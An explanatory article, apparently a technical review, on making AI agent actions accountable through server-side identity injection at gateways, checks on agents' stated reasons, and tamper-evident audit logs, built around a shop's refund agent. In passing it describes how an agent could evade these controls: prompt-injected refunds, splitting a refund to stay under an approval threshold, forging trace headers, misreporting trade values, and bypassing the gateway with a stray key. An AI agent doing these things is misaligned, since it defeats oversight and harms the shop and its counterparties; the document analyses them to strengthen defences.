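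A keystore also helps with accountability. If the shop keeps its key in a file, it can dispute a signed refund by claiming that somebody copied the key. That claim is hard to sustain if the key has never left the device. The shop can still say that somebody misused its agent, but then it has to explain what happened inside its own system.

### Attributes that someone else has checked

So far, the shop has vouched for its own agents. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a standard label for agents, modelled on nutrition labels, in which outside organisations sign the parts they are qualified to judge. The label has ten categories, including the agent's identity, underlying model, permissions and regulatory compliance. In the paper's example, a bank hires a financial reporting agent whose label is signed by the agent's supplier, a compliance consultancy and a cybersecurity firm. Each signature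 includes a date, the scope of the check and a level of confidence. The categories can expire at different times, so a performance figure could lapse within days and a compliance certificate after a year.

IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft that accompanies Web Bot Auth, defines a document in which a signing agent publishes information about itself. A signature lets readers check where such a document came from, which is an improvement on metadata that only the agent's supplier has written, but the content is still self-reported.

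Grogan describes signed attributes as independently validated facts, but a signature doesn't show that a statement is true. If a consultancy signs a statement that the shop's agent always obtains approval for refunds above $400, the payment company knows only who made the statement. The consultancy may have tested last month's version, relied on the supplier's documents or been reluctant to lose a client. Two firms that both relied on the supplier's test results provide little more evidence than one. A label should therefore include how the signer checked each attribute, because an auditor can't verify a rating such as "confidence: high" on its own.

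Attributes also describe a type of agent, whereas an investigation is about a particular action. A good label could help the payment company decide whether to accept any refunds from the shop's agent, but it can't show whether Ana or Ben asked for this one. After an incident, the label is useful if the agent did something the label ruled out, because the payment company can then ask the consultancy what it tested and the shop what it changed afterwards. To find out which of them is at fault, the payment company needs to know which version of the agent was running at 14:02, and a certificate issued six months earlier doesn't contain that.

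## Metadata added by the server or gateway

In server-side injection, a gateway or service fills in metadata from its own authenticated knowledge and discards what the agent sent. A certificate issued six months ago can't show which agent asked for a refund at 14:02, but the shop's gateway handled that request as it happened. If the gateway knows which conversation the request came from, it can put Ana's name in the record and ignore whatever the model wrote.

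Suitable gateways already exist. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven for MCP, including one from Amazon Web Services. Some already supply a little metadata by putting the server's name before each tool's name, so that two tools called "issue_refund" don't collide.

Injection matters because the last service in the chain often receives very little information about who is behind a request. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that authenticates the client, then uses its own credentials to reach the service on the client's behalf. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), the same happens when an MCP server sits between an agent and a database. The database authenticates only the MCP server and can't determine which agent made the request or why. Later services can't record Ana's name unless the gateway or MCP server passes it on.

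### Seven steps for one refund

Suppose the sub-agent requests the $480 refund and the model has written "Ben" in requested_by. The gateway does the following:

1. It authenticates the connection by checking a credential, such as a signed token, that the shop's login system issued for this one conversation.
2. It discards the identity fields in the request, including requested_by and agent_name.
3. It looks up the credential in a table that the login system filled in when the conversation began. The table contains Ana's name, her refund limit of $500 and the copy of the sub-agent that is working for her.
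4. It inserts these values into the request.
5. It decides whether to allow the refund. The amount is within Ana's limit, but because it is above $400, the gateway also looks for a supervisor's approval.
6. It records the request, the inserted values and the decision.
7. It forwards the request to the payment service, using a payment credential that the agent doesn't have.

| Field | Sent by the agent | Forwarded by the gateway | Where the forwarded value comes from |
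|---|---|---|---|
| on_behalf_of | (none) | Ana | The chat login |
| requested_by | Ben | (removed) | |
| agent_name | support-agent | refund-subagent, copy 17 | The credential |
| amount | 480 | 480 | The model |
| reason | duplicate charge | duplicate charge | The model |

The gateway doesn't use the agent's value for requested_by, so it would have forwarded the same request if the model had left the field blank. The procedure therefore corrects both false and missing names. It also removes a reason to invent a name, since the client no longer has to supply one to satisfy a required field. And because the gateway writes the log entry, a crash in the agent's logging software doesn't leave a gap in that log.

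The gateway must discard the old value, because filling in only blank fields would let "Ben" through. Adding Ana's name in a second field with the same label is also unsafe, because the gateway might read one copy and the payment service the other. The shop should still keep the discarded name in its own log as claimed_requested_by. If the model wrote "Ben" in Ana's conversation, something went wrong, and the contradiction may lead an investigator to planted text.

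The gateway has no independent source for the amount or the reason, so those fields are as unreliable as before. Sometimes there is also no individual user, such as Ana, to look up. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) points out that the same server may have to handle calls from a person, which should run under that person's identity, and calls from an automated job, which should run under a service account. If a nightly job issues refunds, the gateway can insert the job's name, but the shop then needs a separate record of who is responsible for the job.

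The lookup can also give the wrong name if one copy of the agent handles both Ana's and Ben's conversations and holds both credentials. The agent could send Ana's refund with Ben's credential, and the gateway would insert "Ben". *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing that avoids this. The platform gives each user a separate container (an isolated software environment). At the start of every session, it puts a new credential for that user in the container, so an agent in Ana's container does not have a credential for Ben.

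But any job the agent submits appears in the scheduler's audit trail as Ana's own. Thareja and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the agent can't exceed its user's privileges and the facility can hold a known person to account. The audit trail doesn't distinguish Ana's jobs from her agent's, though an investigator could compare it with the platform's other records of the agent's activity. For the refund, it is simpler for the gateway to insert both Ana's name and the sub-agent's.

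### Redpanda's design

The Redpanda Agentic Data Plane, which Akidau and colleagues presented in May 2026, applies the same idea to a whole system of agents. It sends identities, rules and audit information through what they call out-of-band channels, which are separate from the messages that the agents read and write. Such a channel has three defining properties:

- **Agent-inaccessible.** The agent can neither read nor write it. The sub-agent couldn't change "Ana" to "Ben" because it would never handle the field.
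- **Deterministic.** Its behaviour follows from configuration and not from a model's judgement. If the limit is ten trades an hour, the gateway counts the trades.
- **Interoperable.** It works across different systems, so an identity established at login can follow a task through a gateway, a message queue and several agents to a database.

Their demonstration manages investment portfolios. One agent looks for market news, another recommends trades, and a third places the orders with a broker. The recommending agent calls a tool named get-positions, which returns a client's holdings but has no parameter for the client's identifier. Instead, the agent presents a credential that the platform issued, and the gateway finds the matching client and inserts the identifier. In a conventional design, the model would supply the identifier, and a mistake or planted text could make it ask for another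 client's portfolio.

The shop could likewise remove requested_by from its refund tool. The model could then never supply a wrong name, but the investigator would lose the clue provided by a discarded wrong name such as "Ben". Either way, the gateway controls only whose account the agent works on, so a misled agent could still recommend a bad trade for the right client.

In their threat model, Akidau and colleagues distrust both the language model, which may be confused, and the program around it, so the design is supposed to work even if an intruder has altered the client software. They assume that an agent may try to read other people's data, exceed its authority or suppress records of its actions. They also assume that administrators write the rules correctly, so the design does not address a rule that gives Ana's agent too much authority.

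Trades above a set value need human approval, and the platform compares the trade's estimated value with the threshold. The paper claims that an agent can't avoid approval by misreporting this value, because the comparison happens after the agent has finished. But the agent produces the estimate, and the paper describes no step in which the platform recalculates it. Checking a false estimate later doesn't correct it, so the rule is safe only if the platform works out the value itself or limits the trade to the amount it compared. The refund is simpler because the gateway checks the same $480 that the payment service pays out.

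Hiding the rules from the agent also gives limited protection. When the gateway refuses a request, the agent gets an ordinary error message, so it could discover the $400 threshold by trying different amounts. It could then split a $480 refund into two of $240. To prevent this, the gateway would need to apply the threshold to the total for each order.

The paper is a vendor's account of a demonstration. It reports no attempts to attack the system, no error rates and no measurements of delay, which Akidau and colleagues leave for future work. The claim that agents can't bypass the controls therefore rests on the design, not on test results. The design is fairly convincing for get-positions, since a model can't falsify a parameter that doesn't exist.

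### Who writes the trace header

In the original refund request, the client software wrote the trace_id. Redpanda's platform instead adds trace headers in the standard W3C Trace Context format each time a request moves from one component to the next. Akidau and colleagues conclude that agents therefore can't leave out steps or invent a false history.

Whether that is true depends on how the platform handles an existing header. Ordinary tracing software usually keeps it so that a trace can continue from one system to the next. If the gateway does the same, an agent can copy the identifier of Ben's conversation into Ana's refund, and the investigator will follow the link to Ben. The agent can also make up a new identifier, which leaves the refund with no history. The standard header also contains a flag for whether the sender recorded the trace. Many tools use this flag to decide which traces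 to keep, so an agent could switch it off to make the trace less likely to be stored.

The gateway should therefore replace the header at the boundary, the first point that the agent doesn't control. The platform opens a trace for Ana's conversation when her message arrives. When the refund request reaches the gateway, the gateway uses the credential to find that trace, discards the agent's header and writes a new one. Akidau and colleagues don't mention whether their platform discards the agent's version, and their conclusion follows only if it does.

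A correct trace can show that the agent read the order history and an email before it requested the refund, but not which of them led to the request, because that link was inside the model.

The design does make it safer to trace where "Ben" came from by comparing the model's output with the tool call. In Redpanda's system, the output passes through one gateway and the tool call through another, so an intruder who altered the client software couldn't also alter the platform's copy of the output.

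### Checking a stated reason

The gateway forwarded "duplicate charge" without verifying that it was true. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to check part of what an agent says about an action. The agent must submit an explanation with fixed fields, such as the kind of request, the tool, the expected effect, the risk level and any untrusted text it has read. The server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, including an intent certificate, which records what the user asked for.

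Each comparison leads to one of three outcomes. The server denies a request if a claim contradicts an important fact, and sends it for human review if something is uncertain or missing. It allows the request only if everything matches and the action is not high-risk. For the refund, the checks could look like this:

| The agent's claim | What the server knows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is for order 7731 | Ana asked for a refund on order 7731 | Match |
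| The refund is at most $4,800 | Ana asked for $480 | Deny |
| The risk is low | The shop classes refunds as high-risk | Review |
| No untrusted text was involved | The agent read a customer's note | Deny |
| The agent is certain | Nothing | No effect |
| The reason is a duplicate charge | Nothing | Not checked |

The amount in the request must not exceed the amount the agent claims, which in turn must not exceed the amount the user authorised. If the agent requests a $4,800 refund but claims $480, the server denies it because the request exceeds the claim. If the agent also claims $4,800, the server denies it because the claim exceeds what Ana authorised.

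The final decision is the strictest result from the ordinary permission check, the check of the explanation, and any other controls on the action. If the permission check refuses a refund, a persuasive explanation can't reverse that. This is a sensible use of a self-reported field, because the agent's statement can count against a request but can't add to its authority.

However, the last row of the table contains the reason for the refund, which Ana's auditor cares about. Zhu and Wang treat free-text reasons as comments for human readers, so their method confirms that the refund matches Ana's request but not that the customer was charged twice. The payment company could check that against its records. The method also assumes that the intent certificate is correct. If a language model misread Ana's message when writing the certificate, the agent's claims could match the certificate and still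 be wrong.

Their main test used 136 invented scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. A separate test connected the checker to software that could create drafts of actions but not carry them out, with 48 serious contradictions. They compared the full method with weaker versions:

| What the server checked | Contradictory requests allowed (of 96) | Contradictory requests that became drafts (of 48) |
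|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent gave any reason | 60 | 48 |
| Whether the explanation had the right format | 55 | 44 |
| Whether the tool, target and amount matched the request | 35 | 28 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so the zeros show only that the software follows its own rules. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks. The results for the weaker versions are more revealing, because many agent systems just store a free-text reason. In this test, storing only a free-text reason let through 60 of the 96 contradictory requests, and the server stopped the other 36 only because it sent all high-risk actions for review.

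Four language models also wrote the explanations, in 224 attempts. Their first attempts led to the expected outcome in 71 of 96 cases, and the figure fell to 66 after the models received feedback on their errors. Two models were right every time at first, while another was right in only seven of 24 cases and often failed because its output didn't fit the format. None of the 64 attempts that should have ended in a denial led to an allowed action. In practice, a legitimate refund may have to wait for a person because the model filled in the form badly.

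A further test used 12 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of security tests for agents. The existing controls had already stopped all 12 by sending them for review, and the new check denied them instead. This means a reviewer no longer has to spot the attack, but it isn't evidence that the check stops attacks that would otherwise succeed. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains the software that the method works with.

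### Recording the refund before it happens

If a gateway forwards a refund request before logging it, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no record. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) describes a gateway that commits evidence of each action to a store before the action runs, and refuses the action if it can't reach the store. Muruaga concludes that the audit trail is complete, in the sense that "no executed action lacks evidence".

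Several events could produce a refund without an entry, or an entry without a refund:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The store fails after the gateway has checked it but before the entry is safe | A refund without an entry, unless the gateway waits for confirmation |
| The payment service crashes after the gateway has written the entry | An entry without a refund |
| The sub-agent calls the payment service directly | A refund without an entry |
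| Somebody deletes the latest entries | A refund without an entry |

The risk from a failing store depends on how the software implements the rule. Muruaga defines the rule as a check that the store is reachable, but elsewhere describes the evidence as already committed before execution. A store can pass the check and then fail before the entry is written, so the gateway should not let the action run until the store confirms that it has saved the entry. The reported tests, which include an unavailable store and one that fails during a session, all had the expected result, but the paper doesn't describe a test in which the store failed between the check and the write.

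An entry without a refund is less serious, but an auditor has to expect it. The gateway writes the entry before the refund is made, so the entry shows only that the gateway allowed a $480 refund, not that anyone received it. When the payment service replies, the gateway needs to add a second entry with the refund number, R-5519. If the second entry is missing, the shop should check with the payment service before it tries again, or the customer may get the money twice.

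The rule can't prevent calls that bypass the gateway or the deletion of entries. Muruaga assumes that every call goes through the gateway and that attackers can't compromise the gateway or the store. The paper acknowledges that the links between entries don't reveal the removal of the most recent ones, so guarding against that depends on how the shop protects stored records. The claim of completeness covers only actions that the gateway allowed, but an investigator also needs entries for blocked attempts, such as an earlier one for $960.

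The trail is complete for allowed actions that cross a working gateway, provided the gateway waits for the log store to confirm each entry and nobody removes any. This is an improvement on logging after the event, but if the log store were down for 0.1% of the year, all refunds would stop for almost nine hours in total. The shop may accept this for payments but not for looking up an order, where a missing entry does less harm.

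### How long the checks take

The best-known objection to checking every call is that it slows the agent down. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. These figures include the time taken to extract the call's content, send it to Aegis and back, look for signs of risk and apply the rules.

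They don't list saving the signed record among these steps. Since Aegis doesn't trace a call back to Ana, the figure also leaves out the lookup that server-side injection needs. Other measurements suggest that neither would change the picture much:

- *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a median of 12.4 milliseconds over 10,000 simulated runs, of which hashing and writing the record took 1.2.
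- *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports a median of 6.34 milliseconds to write an audit entry to a database in a real product, though from only 20 measurements. Writing to memory in a test version took about 0.05 milliseconds, which is faster but doesn't survive a crash.
- Muruaga reports a median of about 0.05 milliseconds for all the authorisation checks, but this leaves out network delays and saving the evidence to the store.

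At 8.3 milliseconds per call, a task with 100 calls takes less than a second longer, while the model may need several minutes to produce the calls. Surapani and colleagues estimate that more elaborate checks, covering the task, the delegation chain and the origin of each argument, could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per call, the same task would take an extra 20 seconds.

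Developers may be tempted to skip the check for minor calls or reuse an earlier decision, and Surapani and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit both shortcuts. For example, a stored decision that Ana may issue refunds could remain in effect after she leaves the shop. The researchers suggest quick checks for calls known to be safe and full checks for the rest. The shop should still record every call, because an investigator may later need the record of one that seemed harmless.

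False alarms probably take up more time than the gateway's delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 ordinary calls. At that rate, 1,000 refunds would produce 12 false alarms, which would take 24 minutes to clear if an employee needed two minutes for each. The gateway would delay the 1,000 refunds by about eight seconds in total.

### Refunds that go around the gateway

A gateway logs only the requests that pass through it. If the sub-agent finds a copy of the payment key in an old configuration file, it can call the payment service directly, and the gateway will neither correct the name nor record the refund.

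The most effective remedy is to give the key only to the gateway. In Redpanda's system, agents never hold a key for the language model provider, so they have to go through the gateway. The shop can also block the agent's network access to everything except the gateway. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, explains that controls are placed at the network boundary because most actions with lasting effects eventually need an outgoing request. But an agent can delete a file on its own computer without one.

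Tool calls can also bypass a product's own checks. *Persona-Execution Separation* describes a product whose approval check runs only when the software authorises a task, and tool calls in a fixed procedure don't go through it. That may be reasonable for routine work, but an auditor who sees the check in the product's documentation could wrongly assume that it covered every call.

Michael Schwartz, head of the identity software company Gluu, made a more general objection at a New York conference in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he said that relying on a gateway implies trust in all traffic beyond it. He wants each service to have its own policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow a request, and to log the engine's decisions.

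He is right about the weakness. If the payment service accepts any request from the shop's network, an intruder on that network can bypass the gateway. The payment service should at least check that each request carries the gateway's signature. It can also apply rules that the gateway can't, because its records show whether it charged order 7731 twice.

But a policy engine at the payment service has no record of who was logged in to the shop's chat. If the gateway doesn't supply Ana's name, the engine has to rely on the agent for it or work without it. Schwartz's proposal therefore works best alongside a gateway. It also produces many more logs, and he acknowledges that people will need better ways to use them. The extra logs are worth having for accountability, because an investigator can look for refunds that appear in the payment service's log but not in the gateway's.

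### In Ana's name, but not at her request

Suppose Ana asks the agent about a delivery, and while working on her request it reads text that a customer planted and requests a $480 refund. The gateway correctly identifies Ana as the person the agent is working for and adds her name. If the log then reads "requested by Ana", that entry is false. An auditor who trusts the gateway's fields but not the model's would be more likely to blame her than if the gateway had not added her name.

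The label should therefore include only facts available to the gateway. "On behalf of Ana" or "from Ana's conversation" is true, but "requested by Ana" is a guess about what she wanted. The gateway can also store the identifier of Ana's last message with the refund, so an investigator can read what she wrote.

A gateway has similar trouble telling harmful calls from ordinary ones. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) finds that permissions for individual calls can't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. For example, an agent allowed to email customers can include one customer's address in an email to another, and the call will look normal.

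This gap was large in Muruaga's tests. The gateway's rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, because theft required a forbidden combination of actions, such as reading a private file and then sending an email. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take, as with an unwanted refund.

The intent certificate that Zhu and Wang propose would catch the refund the agent made while handling the delivery question, because Ana hadn't asked for a refund. The certificate wouldn't help if she had asked the agent to "sort out this customer's complaint", since a refund could be a reasonable way to do that. In that case, the record can show whose authority the agent used, but people still have to judge whether the refund was within her instructions.

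### Mistakes and dishonesty at the gateway

A gateway applies its configuration every time, even when the configuration is wrong. Suppose a model writes the wrong employee's name on 20 of 1,000 refunds. Those errors are probably spread over many employees. If the gateway supplies the name instead, and its table links Ana's account to Ben's name, all 40 refunds from her conversations that month will carry his name. Ben will seem to have an unusual number of refunds, according to the source that investigators consider most reliable.

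A consistent error is easy to find by testing. After every change to the table, the shop can make a test refund from each employee's account and check that the right name appears in the log. It should also test a request that already contains a false name, because a gateway that fails to discard the old value will still pass any test in which the field starts out empty. The shop should keep old versions of the table so that an investigator can check what the gateway would have inserted on the day of the refund.

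The shop's own tests don't protect the payment company from a dishonest shop. A manager who controls the gateway can enter Ben's name in the table, and the gateway will insert it just as it would insert Ana's. Server-side injection moves control over the name from the agent to the operator. That settles most disputes inside the shop over whether Ana, Ben or the model was at fault, but it helps little if the shop is the suspect.

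Running the gateway at the payment company instead would not solve the problem. The payment company can authenticate the shop's connection, so it can insert "the shop" with confidence, but it has never seen Ana log in. It could ask her to log in to its own website before each refund, but that would remove much of the convenience the agent was supposed to provide. Otherwise it has to take her name from the shop, which can rewrite every part of the record except what the payment company keeps itself, such as the time, the amount and the refund number.

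## Tamper-evident logs

If the shop sends the payment company a hash of its whole log every hour, the company can detect when the shop rewrites its own records, though it can't prevent it. Tamper-evident logs work on this principle.

Whether an auditor can rely on a log depends on three separate properties, and tamper evidence provides only some of what an auditor needs:

| Property | How the refund log could fail | Does tamper evidence help? |
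|---|---|---|
| Truth: the entry was correct when written | The model wrote "Ben" and the software logged it | No |
| Integrity: the entry has not changed since | A manager later replaced "Ana" with "Ben" | Yes |
| Completeness: every refund has an entry | A manager deleted the entry | Yes, if someone outside the shop has a recent hash |
| Completeness | The refund never reached the log | No |

Whether a log entry is true depends mostly on who writes it. To find refunds that never reached the log, the auditor needs records kept by someone else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which proposes a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

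### Four refunds in a hash chain

In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here are four refunds from one afternoon. The hashes are invented, with four characters instead of the usual 64.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 7702, $35, Ben | 0000 | 9c41 |
| 2 | Order 7731, $480, Ana | 9c41 | 51be |
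| 3 | Order 7745, $60, Ana | 51be | e07a |
| 4 | Order 7750, $390, Ben | e07a | 2d98 |

If a manager changes "Ana" to "Ben" in entry 2, an auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets b3f0 instead of 51be. If the manager also replaces the stored hash with b3f0, entry 2 passes this check, but entry 3 still has 51be as its previous hash, so the auditor finds a mismatch there.

The manager can repair that too. Anyone can compute the hashes, so the manager can work out new ones for entries 3 and 4, and the altered chain will then have no errors. It will end in a different hash, though, perhaps c86e instead of 2d98. An auditor can detect the change only by comparing the last hash with a copy that the manager couldn't alter.

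Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the manager doesn't have to recompute anything. Without entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain ending in e07a. An auditor who sees only the log would conclude that the shop issued three refunds. If the payment company has kept 2d98, the auditor can tell that the log has changed, but not what the missing entry contained.

A saved hash protects only the entries that came before it. If the payment company last received a hash at 14:30 and the shop logged entry 4 at 14:55, the manager can delete that entry without detection until the next hash goes out at 15:30.

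*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF for a common log format, recommends ending each session with a closing record that contains a hash covering the whole session and preferably the number of entries. A missing closing record then looks suspicious, but a crash also leaves a session without one, and the proposal recommends that monitoring software add a substitute after a crash. The manager could therefore delete the entry for the last refund along with the closing record and make the Deletion look like a crash. The proposal also recommends storing the session hash in a separate system, which would expose the deletion if the manager can't alter that system.

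A hash chain can also raise false alarms. The records {"order":7731,"amount":480} and {"amount":480,"order":7731} mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a program that saves the fields in a different order will appear to have tampered with the log. Log formats avoid this by specifying exactly how to write each record before hashing it.

### Twenty hashes for a million records

To check one refund in a long chain, the payment company would need every entry from that refund to the latest hash it trusts. This could be hundreds of thousands of entries, most of them about other companies' customers.

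A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains:

```
             root = H(p, q)
            /              \
      p = H(a, b)      q = H(c, d)
       /      \         /      \
      a        b       c        d
    7702     7731    7745     7750
```

Suppose the payment company has kept the root and wants to check that the refund on order 7731 is in the log. The shop sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes a and q. The payment company computes b from the entry, p from a and b, and the root from p and q. If the result matches the root it kept, the entry was in the log in exactly that form.

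The proof needs two hashes for four records, and one more each time the number of records doubles. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough for a million records. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes. The payment company doesn't have to see any other refund.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. If the shop adds four more refunds, the new root is H(old root, r), where r is the combined hash of the four new entries. The shop sends r, and the payment company combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the shop had altered or removed any of the first four entries, it could not feasibly find a value of r that worked. The proof needs a few more hashes when the number of entries isn't a power of two, but still only about 20 for a million records.

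Neither proof shows that the shop logged every refund. But if the payment company's books contain refund R-5519 and the shop can't supply an inclusion proof for it, the shop has to explain why the refund isn't in its log.

### One log, two histories

Suppose Ben complains, and the shop shows him a log in which Ana asked for the refund, but shows the payment company a log in which Ben asked for it. Each log has its own root and proofs that are valid against it. Ben and the payment company would discover the difference if they compared roots, but they may never speak to each other.

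A witness can prevent this. It keeps the latest checkpoint (the root and the number of entries) and signs a new one only if the shop supplies a valid consistency proof linking the two. If Ben and the payment company both require the same witness's signature, the shop can't get both histories signed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records what agents do and uses several witnesses to prevent conflicting histories. The paper notes that this risk was identified in Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates, but the remedy was left for later.

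With several witnesses, the protection against conflicting histories depends on how many signatures are required. Suppose the payment company accepts any checkpoint signed by three of five witnesses. Two conflicting histories need six signatures, so at least one witness has to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, but one dishonest witness could be enough to get both histories accepted. If the payment company requires four signatures, at least three witnesses have to sign both histories, so the protection holds even if two are dishonest. But the shop then can't get a new checkpoint accepted when two witnesses are offline.

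A commercial product with witnesses was due for release by the end of September 2026. According to the vendor's account in Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, Traefik's gateway records allowed and refused requests, along with the person and agent behind each one. It commits hashes of these records to a log, and outside witnesses check that each checkpoint extends the last. The witnesses receive no requests or log contents, so the shop could use one without showing it any customer data.

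Traefik's founder says, without giving test results, that a witness lets an auditor challenge a rewritten history even if the operator controls the log and its signing key. That is true for entries the witness has already covered, but not for those added since the last checkpoint. The product also lets a company put the witness under its own risk team. This could help settle a dispute between Ana and Ben, since the people who run the gateway wouldn't control the witness. The payment company would have less reason to trust that witness, because the risk team also works for the shop.

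### What a stolen key can rewrite

An intruder who steals the key the shop uses to sign its log could alter last week's entries and sign them again. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described forward integrity, a property that means an intruder who steals the key today can't use it to alter and re-sign yesterday's entries.

One way to achieve it is to change the key regularly, using a function H that nobody can reverse. Suppose the shop starts on Monday with a secret key, k₁, and gives the payment company a copy. The shop's software uses k₁ to compute a code for each of Monday's entries. At midnight it computes k₂ = H(k₁) and deletes k₁. It replaces the current key in the same way every night.

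An intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds k₄. They can compute k₅ and all later keys, but not k₃ or any earlier key, because a hash can't feasibly be reversed, so they can't produce a valid code for an altered entry from Tuesday. The payment company can compute every key from k₁ and check the whole week. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for keeping logs on untrusted machines. It takes little computation and also prevents an intruder from reading earlier entries.

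The intruder can still write false entries from Thursday onwards and alter the entries the shop made earlier that day. Changing the key after every entry would protect those earlier entries. But forward integrity depends on the shop deleting its old keys. A manager who copied k₁ on Monday can rewrite the whole week. The method therefore protects an honest shop from an intruder but does little to protect the payment company from a dishonest shop. A witness helps against both, because neither the intruder nor the manager has the witness's key.

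### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale to rate the protection of an agent's log. Only two of the approaches they surveyed provided any records with tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

| Level | Protection | What a manager at the shop could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Edit or delete any entry |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | Change the contents of an entry, if the storage allows it |
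| 2: hash-chained | A changed entry breaks the later links | Recompute the later hashes, or delete the last entry |
| 3: signed | Others can check the signatures without relying on the original system | Sign a different history, with access to the key |

The scale is useful for comparing products, but a higher level isn't better in every respect. For example, append-only storage prevents someone from deleting the last entry, while a hash chain on an ordinary disk does not.

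None of the scale's four levels requires anyone outside the shop to keep a hash of the log. A log that the shop signs itself gets the highest rating, yet a manager with the key could remove the $480 refund and sign what remains. For disputes between two companies, the scale needs a fifth level for logs with an outside witness.

### What the systems detected, and what they missed

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. It links events in a hash chain, puts each batch of 100 into a Merkle tree, and publishes each tree's root on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They made each kind of change at ten positions in the log, including the last two.

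| Change | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All of these, with published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder events | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed only one edit and one deletion, both involving the last event. The 90% detection rate therefore results from testing ten positions. The chain would detect a change to a randomly chosen event 99.99% of the time, but would never detect a change to the latest event.

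The Merkle tree caught changes to the last event because the software had already saved the hashes for that batch. Events in an unfinished batch don't have this protection. The test also seems to assume that the attacker doesn't recompute the hashes, because the chain alone would have caught nothing if they had. The researchers acknowledge that a copy on another machine is needed to detect whether an intruder has removed a log's latest entries.

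The reported overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event includes ordinary logging. Ordinary logging alone took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Finishing a batch took around 30 milliseconds, mainly to prepare the blockchain transaction, and the software could do that in the background.

NovaFabric stores each run of an agent as a signed package with a time certified by an outside authority and an entry in a Merkle log. The packages averaged 76 kilobytes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili doesn't report how long the sealing takes. Verification caught all three kinds of tampering tested: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the certified time. These examples came from the software's own test suite, so they show that the checks work but not how well the checks would withstand a determined attacker.

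An early version of NovaFabric recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any real run, and it reported no error. If the shop had used that version, an auditor could have found a properly sealed record without the supervisor's approval for the refund, even if the supervisor had given it.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap by comparing the records with a list of the kinds of event that each test should have produced. After repairs, the records contained an average of 65.2% of the expected kinds. The list includes some kinds that the software can't yet capture, so this figure doesn't mean that the software lost 35% of events.

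Another fault put a false number in NovaFabric's sealed record. When the software replayed a run, the record gave a count of tool calls answered from stored data, although the software had answered none that way. A check of the seal would have confirmed only that nobody had altered the false number. The developer has since corrected the fault.

### What a blockchain adds

A public blockchain is a shared database that many computers maintain, so no single party can easily rewrite it. If the shop publishes its roots there, an auditor can check the log against them, much as they would against a witness's copies.

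Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the advantage of a blockchain is that parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. The shop and the payment company already have a contract, so they can name a witness in it, or the payment company can keep the shop's roots itself. But the customer's bank has no contract with the shop and may distrust a witness that the other two chose. The bank could check a public blockchain without relying on the shop or the payment company, even if the shop had gone out of business.

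The bank still has to find out which blockchain account belongs to the shop's log. The researchers expect the shop to announce this separately. Without that announcement, the shop could publish two histories from two accounts and later point to the one it preferred.

The researchers acknowledge that an operator can delay publishing a root, and that only outside monitoring of the blockchain would reveal the delay. If the shop destroys the records and nobody else has a copy, the root shows only that a log existed.

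Frequent publication costs more but leaves less time for undetected changes. The researchers measured the resources used by 100 test transactions and estimated the cost of logging 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

| Events per batch | Time covered by a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
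| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees vary, so these figures are only illustrative. Cost is hardly an objection on the cheaper network, but the experiments didn't include a witness, so they don't show that a blockchain works better than one. The researchers accept that companies which have already agreed on an auditor may find other methods cheaper and simpler. The shop and the payment company are in that position, so a witness should be enough for them. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

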